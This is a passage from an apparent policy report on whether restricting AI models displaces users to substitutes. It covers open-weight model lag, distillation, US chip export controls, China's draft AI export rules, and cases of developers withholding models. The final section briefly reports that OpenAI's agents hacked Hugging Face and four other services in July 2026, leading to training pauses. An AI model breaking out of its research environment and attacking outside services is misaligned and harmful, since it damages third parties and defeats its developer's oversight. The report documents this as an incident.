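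For general performance, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the open models Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo 93 and 177 days behind, respectively, on 3 December 2026. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, had fitted a straight line to the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on that same date. He did not take the forecast seriously because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed at just under five months, and Raschka's measurements seem to support his scepticism.

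For a displaced user, though, whether open models are good enough may matter more than whether they have caught up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. So although the general lag changed little over that period, a programmer who lost a closed service in 2026 would have had a much better substitute than one who lost it in 2025.

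People who run a model at home have to accept one several months further behind the best closed models than people who rent a server. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. Home users are also the hardest for a government to reach.

### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it large numbers of questions and tasks, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer needs only access to the service, not the stronger model's weights. It still has to build a capable model first, but distillation saves it much of the work of finding good training examples.

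Distillation is central to several American claims about Chinese progress. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that distillation is widely believed to explain much of the Chinese companies' progress, and that several leading companies deny it.

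Fable 5 had been publicly available for three days in June and about two weeks in July when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had some other access, Fable 5's answers could have influenced only the last stage of Kimi K3's training. Older Claude models were available for much longer, so these dates don't rule out distillation from them.

The Decoder suggests that distillation would also explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploit development. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a training set built from Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. This is plausible, but the results are weak evidence for it, because exploit development is hard and a model trained without Claude's answers might be just as weak at it. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 also fits the explanation poorly. CAISI found it about four months behind on cyber tasks and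 six months behind overall, but if blocked answers were holding back Chinese models' cyber skills in particular, the cyber lag should be longer. The comparison is not decisive, because nobody has shown that Zhipu relied on distillation either.

Closed developers have made distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and companies increasingly hide their models' intermediate reasoning, which leaves followers only the final answers to train on. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag of Chinese models could grow from between three and six months to about nine months because of such measures and reduced access to chips. This forecast does not separate the effects of the two causes.

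Restricting a closed service could therefore have two opposite effects on open models. Some of the service's users would switch to open models, but the developers of those models could no longer collect its answers for training, so their models would improve more slowly. This slowdown would be small if other closed services of similar quality remained available, because developers could collect answers from those instead. It would also take time to appear, since developers would keep the answers they had already collected. The June suspension of Fable 5 was too short and too narrow to slow open models much.

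A restriction aimed at a particular skill could do more. A developer that stops its model from answering requests about cyberattacks withholds that skill from both ordinary users and trailing developers. But the same block also stops defenders from getting help, as Hugging Face found.

### Delay, diffusion and time for defenders

A lag such as "five months behind" is a reasonable estimate of the delay a restriction would achieve only if the restriction applied to every closed model at that level and started on the day the first one appeared. If a government acts three months after the launch, open models following their usual course will arrive two months later, so the restriction achieves a delay of at most two months. The delay could exceed the lag only if the restriction also slowed open developers, for example by depriving them of closed models' answers to train on.

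Critics of restriction use the lag to argue that capabilities spread regardless. Ten days after GLM-5.2's release, in a newsletter headed "Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot", Uren (2026) agreed with the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies that it was too late to confine powerful offensive capabilities to responsible users. That conclusion was premature for the most advanced skills, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on CAISI's version of ExploitBench and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. The lag is also a poor measure of how fast capabilities would spread without restrictions, because limits on chip exports and on access to closed services were already in force when researchers measured it.

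AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders, which corresponds to the adaptation buffer. But most defenders can't start preparing on the day a closed model reaches a new level, because they may not have access to it. Their time may also run out before an open model catches up, since an attacker needs only enough capability for a particular attack. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, starting from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The fixes revealed where the flaws were, so the model did not have to match the best closed models at finding them. For this kind of attack, defenders have only the time between a fix's publication and its installation, and a lag of six or seven months elsewhere gives them no extra protection.

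People also disagree about how well defenders can use the time they have. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, answers that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Commey's window formula supports Papadatos to the extent that defenders are slow to deploy, because a longer window then adds little once attackers have a substitute.

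None of these estimates can show whether a restriction changed the lag. Open models took four months to match Opus 4.6, which no government had restricted, on short cyber tasks. If they later took four months to match a restricted model, the restriction would seem to have had little effect on the supply of substitutes. A shorter lag might mean that displaced demand had encouraged open developers, and a longer one might mean that they had lacked the restricted model's answers to train on. A researcher would need to compare several restricted and unrestricted models to distinguish these effects from the ordinary variation between releases.

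## Case reports: government controls on chips and on open weights

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow Chinese companies in developing AI models. The controls act on a chokepoint, but some chips have got through anyway, so they are a useful test of the claim that imperfect enforcement still affects how fast a capability spreads. In 2026, officials in Washington and Beijing also considered limits on open-weight models, the main substitutes in the displacement argument.

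### Why governments can control chips

Model weights can be copied, so a single leak may supply everyone who wants them. But somebody who smuggles 1,000 chips into China has to take the same risks again to supply more. In this respect chips resemble the drugs in Becker and colleagues' model, where enforcement raises the cost of every unit.

Training a large model also takes thousands of chips in one place, with a lot of electricity and cooling, so the most important buyers are hard to hide. Very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Tarun Chhabra worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and now heads national security policy at Anthropic, which supports the controls and competes with Chinese developers. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of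 AI Competition*, he says the advantage lasts only until China can make equivalent chips itself. So even supporters of the controls don't expect them to work indefinitely.

### Four years of rules and workarounds

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, first required a licence for chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which nearly matched its best chips but exchanged data more slowly. BIS restricted those a year later, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20.

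| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the A100, H100 and similar chips | Nvidia sold versions with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Licences for those versions, and for exports to other countries on behalf of Chinese companies | Nvidia sold the H20, and Chinese companies rented stronger chips abroad |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, extending licences to most countries | The government announced in May that it would not enforce the rule |
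| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | The government agreed to allow sales again in July |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200, for a 25% fee | Beijing discouraged purchases |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Too recent to tell |

The H200 is much stronger than the H20, and Gomes sees the decision to sell it as a broader shift away from the Biden administration's approach. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying the H200 to increase demand for domestic chips. Beijing's policy has therefore caused some of China's chip shortage since then.

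The AI Diffusion Rule would also have controlled the weights of advanced closed models while exempting published weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this gave countries with limited access to American technology a reason to favour open models. Qiu and colleagues' model predicts something similar for rules that burden only closed models. But the United States never enforced the rule, so nobody could observe whether developers would have responded that way.

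The longest-lasting workaround was renting access to chips. The October 2023 rule covered chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but didn't say whether this included chips that a Chinese company would only use remotely. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was outside the export rules. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand for the chips then collapsed in China and rose in nearby countries, with Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly among the ten largest importers. Some of those chips probably also went on to China.

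This was displacement, but the rented chips remained in data centres that depended on American suppliers, so the US government could still restrict their use, and it did so in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule can also apply to chips already installed in data centres. It came into force on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

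The unit is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 15,832 units, so the limit is equivalent to 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts it at about 750. At 40% of their top 8-bit speed, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the largest that Epoch AI attributes to a Chinese developer. The limit covers one data centre or several linked ones, so a company might still rent fewer chips in each of several unconnected data centres. That would be more useful for serving customers than for training, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly.

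The gap had been open for three years by then, though BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, recorded in June 2026, the former State Department official Chris McGuire discussed two other loopholes. One, for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, had prompted an emergency fix, and the other, involving chip factories, was still open.

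Governments can also abandon a control for reasons unrelated to evasion. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses at least half owned by them. Six weeks later it suspended the change for a year. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion* (2025) reports that in exchange China suspended new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China dominates rare earth refining, so each country gave up some control over a chokepoint.

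### How short of chips Chinese developers are

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China had 15%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chip controls, although people often cite it as evidence that they work. American companies would have had more chips anyway because they spend so much. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the largest companies' spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $725 billion for 2026.

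Training runs differ by a similar factor. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), Epoch AI estimates the largest Chinese runs at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ by 20 October 2026. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, says OpenAI used 10²⁶ for GPT-6 Astra, five times the estimate for the largest Chinese runs.

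If computing power were all that mattered, a developer with a fifth of the leader's would take about 21 months to catch up, at the rate of efficiency gains that Pilz and colleagues cite for image classification. Researchers have measured lags nearer four to eight months for the best open models, most of which are Chinese. Chinese developers may have made up the difference through distillation and published research, or language models may be becoming more efficient faster than image classifiers did. The estimates of computing power used in training are also rough, because companies rarely publish the figures.

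Some Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been a problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In a paper on its V3.2 model in December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because its training had used less computation. A month later Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of his team's computing power. Any developer has an incentive to blame its equipment for a disappointing result, but these complaints are specific and come from companies that otherwise had good news to report. They are probably better evidence than the comparisons of national totals that the controls have had an effect, though they don't show how large it was.

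### Smuggled chips

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. In June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, so 140,000 chips would fill 68 clusters of that size if the buyers could bring them together.

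Criminal cases provide firmer but much smaller figures. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. That total includes attempted exports and equals a little over 5,000 chips at around $30,000 each. A larger investigation may be under way. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026) reports that several federal agencies wanted to add a company called Megaspeed to a list of suspected smugglers, and that a senator had asked why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified warning about it in May 2026. The suspicions about Megaspeed remain unproven.

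Smuggling on this scale shows that people are evading the controls, but also that the controls have made chips scarce, since a company that could legally buy what it wanted would have little reason to pay a smuggler. By the central estimate, enough chips were smuggled to have supported several leading Chinese models, so the success of those models can't be used as evidence that chips don't matter until it is known which chips the developers used. Michael Kratsios alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on export-controlled Nvidia chips, according to CEPA, another Washington think tank. If he is right, Kimi K3 is evidence of poor enforcement, and little can be inferred from it about what Chinese developers can do without American hardware.

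### Whether the controls encouraged open models

Graylin and Rosenwasser believe that US chip controls backfired, and that denying China the best chips may have forced it to build cheaper, open and self-sufficient AI systems and give them away. They point out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. They also report that Chinese open models went from under 2% of OpenRouter traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026.

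The argument about efficiency has some direct support. In its paper on V3, DeepSeek describes designing its training software around the H800's connections, which were slow only because of the American rules. But DeepSeek published those methods, so American developers could use them too, with many more chips. The shared efficiency gain therefore does not by itself help the side with less hardware catch up.

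The dates fit the claim about openness less well. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the Chinese government's phrase "open source and openness" to a 2017 plan, five years before the controls. Tsinghua University and Zhipu published the weights of a large model, GLM-130B, in August 2022, two months before the first rule. The controls can't have caused either, although they may have strengthened an existing tendency.

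Chinese companies under the same chip controls also made different decisions. In July 2026, Alibaba and ByteDance kept their best models closed, while DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot published the weights of theirs, so scarce chips did not make openness unavoidable. Webster suggests that the shortage has a narrower effect, making it hard for start-ups to serve users while training their next model. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the models for those users. This would explain why the companies with large cloud businesses stayed closed. But start-ups also publish weights to attract investors, staff and attention, which they would want with or without the controls.

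The controls may have done more to encourage a Chinese chip industry. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argues that export restrictions work for a while but create alternative suppliers that tend to remain. It cites a report that a Chinese developer used domestic chips to train a model released in June 2026. Foreign encryption companies grew in a similar way in the 1990s, and in both cases it is unclear how much of the growth would have happened anyway. China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese developers a reason to buy from it.

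We can't observe how China's AI industry would have developed by 2026 without the controls. Its developers might have trained on five times as much computing power and caught up with the Americans, or they might have bought Nvidia chips, worked less on efficiency and ended up about where they are. Europe is a poor comparison group because its developers have had much easier access to the chips but differ from China's in funding and many other ways. There is fairly good evidence that the controls held Chinese developers back to some extent, but the number of months they were delayed is unknown. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* similarly argues that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

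### A few suppliers of new open models

Chip controls target model training. Once a developer has published a model, a government has no comparable chokepoint, but it may have one over the next release, because few companies can both afford to train a strong model and are willing to give it away. According to the Atlantic Council, the strongest open-weight models have consistently come from Chinese laboratories since 2025.

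Many other developers depend on these releases. Just Security reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the previous year, and that people had built more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed how they were building their models, 23 used an existing open-weight model for at least part of the work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0. The Japanese government partly funded it, and its configuration files showed it was based on DeepSeek V3.

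Open-weight distribution is therefore decentralised, but the supply of new open frontier models depends on a handful of Chinese companies. They could keep their next models closed, and Beijing could order them to. Continued progress in open models depends on companies that answer to a government, although the displacement argument usually rests on the assumption that progress will continue whatever governments do.

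### The American debate about Chinese models

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, as Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, reports. American officials and commentators had begun discussing several responses within days of the model's announcement:

- a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models;
- sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models, which the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, hinted at;
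- adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it;
- official guidance that would make it legally riskier for businesses to use the models, an idea that CEPA attributes to Dean Ball of OpenAI.

The Entity List limits what a developer can buy, so it would do little to stop an American from downloading that developer's model. Uren (2026) nevertheless wrote on 24 July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese companies to the list to protect American investment in frontier models.

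Nearly 200 start-ups objected, telling the administration that they relied on Chinese open models because they could not afford the leading closed ones. Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies supported a broader letter, which Microsoft (2026) published. The letter acknowledged that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that prohibition was the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Hugging Face's experience during the July break-in supports that point.

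Most participants had commercial interests in the outcome. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, while Anthropic and OpenAI were losing business to cheaper Chinese ones. It also cites a New York Times report that both Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and considered those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can favour some restrictions without wanting a ban.

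CNAS (2026) argued in August for restricting Chinese open models, on the grounds that the Chinese military's use of them threatened Americans and that their popularity with American companies was displacing domestic open-source developers. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compared a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices. Just Security objected to a different proposal, to limit open releases by American developers, because it expected Chinese progress to continue unaffected and users of open models worldwide to switch to Chinese ones. This applies the displacement argument to countries, and it is fairly persuasive here because good, free Chinese substitutes already exist.

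According to the New York Times report, the White House preferred to ban particular models on national security grounds rather than ban all of them. CEPA later judged that the opponents of restriction seemed to be winning. The government's new voluntary checks before release applied only to closed models, and the Commerce Secretary was reportedly considering ways to encourage American companies to publish more open models. The November rule on renting chips also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced controls on the weights of closed models.

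### What a ban would have to reach

In November, when a ban was still hypothetical, Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what one would look like and whether a government could implement it. The answers depend largely on whose use the government wants to stop.

A ban would reach American cloud companies and hosting sites most easily, because they are few, have assets in the country, and would probably obey. Ordinary businesses would mostly obey too, because their customers, insurers and auditors might ask which models they use. A ban could therefore remove a large share of commercial use even if no files were recalled. Most of those businesses would presumably move to closed American models or to open ones from American developers, a shift officials would regard as benign displacement. Start-ups would suffer much of the harm. Suhail Doshi, of the start-up Particle,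 predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die", though his own business was at stake.

Regulators writing a rule that named Kimi K3 would have to decide whether it also covered models made by training Kimi K3 further, combining it with another model or distilling it. If the rule excluded them, a company could comply by switching to a lightly altered copy. If it included them, companies would need to know the origins of every model they used, which the Rakuten case suggests aren't always obvious.

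A ban would barely reach users abroad or individuals who already have the weights, and attackers who have downloaded a model don't face audits. A ban meant to stop cyberattacks would therefore mainly affect people who don't commit them, but one meant to protect American developers from cheap competition, or to keep Chinese software out of sensitive companies, could largely succeed.

### Beijing's draft export controls

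China can act before a company releases a model's weights. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that the Chinese Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) says the options went as far as barring public release. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* urges caution about the Reuters report, which relied on three unnamed sources. Two of the sources said the scope was still under discussion and any limits might cover only future models.

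In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, encouraged open source and called for stronger safeguards against losing control of AI. Webster reads the two statements together as a sign that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness and security. He adds that Beijing can stop releases, so its officials evidently did not consider Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 an unacceptable risk.

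The ministry published a draft on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. A company would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that met any one of three conditions:

- training that took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
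- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or use.

ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model met the training condition and only four met the size condition, including Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. A developer could avoid the size condition by making a slightly smaller model, but the top-ten condition would cover most models in demand abroad. Separately, the draft would ban outright the export of AI that can write and adapt malicious code well enough to attack critical systems.

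For open models, the exemptions matter more than the thresholds. The draft does not cover technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rules are final. For future open-source work, a ministry spokesperson promised "automatic licensing" that would let exports proceed once a company had registered them, according to *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the state media outlet Global Times. Colville asks whether this would be extra paperwork or a new means of control. Registration would change little if officials always accepted it, but it would still give them advance notice of each release and a chance to object.

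The draft may also favour closed services over open weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Beijing law firm's guide to the changes, says that model services would fall outside the controls, while giving weights to a foreign customer could require a licence. Customers abroad could then keep using a Chinese model through its developer's service, but might be unable to run it themselves. The ministry explains in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) that installing a covered model on machines overseas would count as an export, though licences could be automatic if the Chinese provider owned the machines.

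The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. However, one part took effect on 16 October, requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that it is still unclear which activities they must register. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

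In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri sees the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its longtime embrace of open-weight models, which would affect foreign governments and companies. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply of these models but is not doing so now. The promise of automatic licences fits her reading better, at least until the ministry publishes final rules.

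Raschka's figures for December 2026 give a rough idea of how much users of open models would lose if Chinese releases stopped. In those figures, Amazon Ergo, an American model, is almost three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Users would keep the copies of Kimi they already had. If Ergo's successors were the best alternative, American open models would overtake those copies after about three months, and from then on the open-weight lag would be nearly six months instead of three. A user who lost access to a closed service would still have a substitute, but a noticeably worse one.

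## Case reports: developers that held back or paused alone

Developers sometimes restrict themselves by withholding a finished model or pausing work on the next one. These restrictions are also unilateral, because rivals can carry on. A company has little reason to evade its own decision, so the outcome depends mainly on how soon someone else supplies what it held back and what people do in the meantime.

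| Case | What the developer held back | For how long | What others could use meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Weights of the largest version | Nine months | A university group's replica, after six months |
| LLaMA (Meta, 2023) | Weights, except from approved researchers | About a week | The leaked weights |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | Access, except for selected defenders | Nine weeks, until a similar public model with safeguards | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and open models for parts of the work |
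| First training pause (OpenAI, summer 2026) | Some training of new models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Every model already released |
| Second training pause (OpenAI, September 2026) | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Every model already released |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | A release planned for October | Between two and seven weeks, until its successor | GPT-6 Astra and rivals' models |

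The last column lists what people could have used, which may differ from what they actually used. Nobody has published data on users who switched in any of these cases.

### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, which was unusual at the time. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. As it explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it therefore published only the smallest version at first, then a larger one in May and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models.

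By late August, a group at Brown University had trained its own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and published the weights. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they did this because OpenAI had not released its largest model and they wanted others to be able to build on a model of that size. They also pointed out that delaying a release works only if the model is hard to replicate. Another programmer had started a similar attempt by June. To judge by *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, one of the main obstacles was poor documentation for Google's AI chips, so the programmer had to work out how to use them by trial and error.

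The builders gave the restriction as their reason for building a replacement. This is unusually direct evidence for the step in the displacement argument where a restriction leads somebody to build one. The replacement shortened the delay from nine months to about six.

The GPT-2 case is much weaker evidence about current models. OpenAI had described how GPT-2 worked, and a small university group could get enough computing power to train a similar model. The open model Kimi K3 has nearly 1,900 times as many parameters as GPT-2. A few students who object to a company withholding a model of that size can't train their own, and a rival company that can afford to will usually have been planning to anyway.

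OpenAI used the nine months to study the model with outside partners and look for misuse. It found minimal evidence of misuse, which helped persuade it to publish the larger versions. There may have been little misuse because the delay gave people time to prepare, or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous. OpenAI may also have missed some misuse, since it couldn't observe what people did with downloaded copies.

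### How LLaMA leaked

Meta tried to limit access to LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers. From 24 February 2023, people at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could apply for the weights if they accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the full set on 4chan.

*Runaway LLaMA* reports that users quickly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta responded with takedown requests. Somebody asked Meta to add the torrent link to its own GitHub page, according to CyberScoop. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Stability AI, a smaller company, had earlier planned to offer its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights,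 but they leaked after 12 days. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that research into a model's social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so neither company gained enough time for much of it.

The LLaMA leak was more a failure to keep a secret than a case of displacement, because nobody had to build a substitute. Giving weights to many people makes a leak likely even if nearly all of them are trustworthy. If 1,000 people each had a 0.3% chance of passing the files on, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. A hosted service avoids this particular risk because users never receive the weights.

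The leak may have had a lasting effect on open models. The forum r/LocalLLaMA is named after LLaMA, and the study of it covers posts from March 2023 onward, the month of the leak. But the forum might have grown just as quickly if Meta had published the weights itself, as it did for later versions under licences that allowed some commercial use. The restriction delayed the general spread of the weights by a week, and the licence probably discouraged companies from openly using the leaked copies for somewhat longer.

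### Mythos Preview and a head start for defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, but did not release the model to the public. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a group of eleven organisations. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI models, listed Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation among the partners. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

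Anthropic said it wanted defenders to start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. This is a real example of Commey's defender-first window. Anthropic assumed that substitutes would appear and claimed only that it could affect who got the capability first.

The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic wrote that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, report and repair them. Both the count and the severity ratings are Anthropic's own, and a flaw remains dangerous until users install the repair. The update therefore shows that the partners used the time, but it does not establish how much safer users became as a result.

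The window was also short. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards, which the government suspended three days later. Under Commey's formula, a nine-week window gives defenders about a 33% chance of deploying protection before attackers find a substitute, or 30% if attackers need only 5.5 months on average. Those figures rest on his illustrative values, and they are too pessimistic if Fable 5's safeguards kept attackers from using its most dangerous skills. They still suggest that repairing software, the slow part of the process, needed more than nine weeks.

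The closest substitute in general use was another closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also came out in April. OpenAI must have trained it before knowing what Anthropic would withhold, so it was not a response to Anthropic's decision.

### What other models reproduced

Two security companies soon argued that the restriction had little point because models that anyone could use already had much of the capability. One was Stanislav Fort's company, AISLE, whose own system for finding flaws competes with the approach Anthropic was promoting. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code, and asked small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, to assess it. All eight models found the best-known flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully explained a second, subtler flaw.

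Finding a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding it in a program with hundreds of thousands of files, where someone must first work out which part to read. Fort acknowledged this and described his tests as narrow probes, not evidence that open models could carry out the whole process alone.

A reader then suggested testing the models on code that developers had already repaired. Fort gave six models the flawed and repaired versions of the first example, three times each. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only one model was right every time. If those rates applied to 1,000 pieces of code, 10 of them flawed, the models would find all 10 and raise 660 false alarms. The real false-alarm rate would probably be lower, because repaired code looks more like flawed code than most code does. But a model that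 reported a flaw in everything would also have passed the original test.

Fort answers that a good system around the model can filter out the false alarms, and that the expertise needed to build one is scarcer than the model. This seems a reasonable description of defensive work. It also means that a company with that expertise can replace much more of what Mythos Preview does than a volunteer who maintains a small project can. Commey draws a similar distinction between well-resourced attackers and distributed defenders.

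The second company, Vidoc Security, made a broader but more cautious claim. It wrote in *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* that public models could reproduce representative findings in five pieces of software, or at least make meaningful progress on them. It concluded that defenders should prepare for attackers who already have these capabilities. Public models include closed models that anyone can pay to use, such as GPT-5.5, as well as open-weight ones. A replication with closed models would show that Anthropic's restriction was easy to get round, but would not support the claim that it pushed anyone towards channels that are harder to govern.

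Both companies also knew which flaws they were looking for, and neither tested the capability that worried Anthropic most. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's main concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Fort agreed that the open models did not do the most inventive part of that work, though he expected the gap to narrow if the models had access to tools. On CAISI's exploit-development test, Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2, which came out two months later. So the restriction withheld some capability, even though part of what Anthropic advertised in April was already available.

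### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed failures to contain its own models. The first came after a July attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

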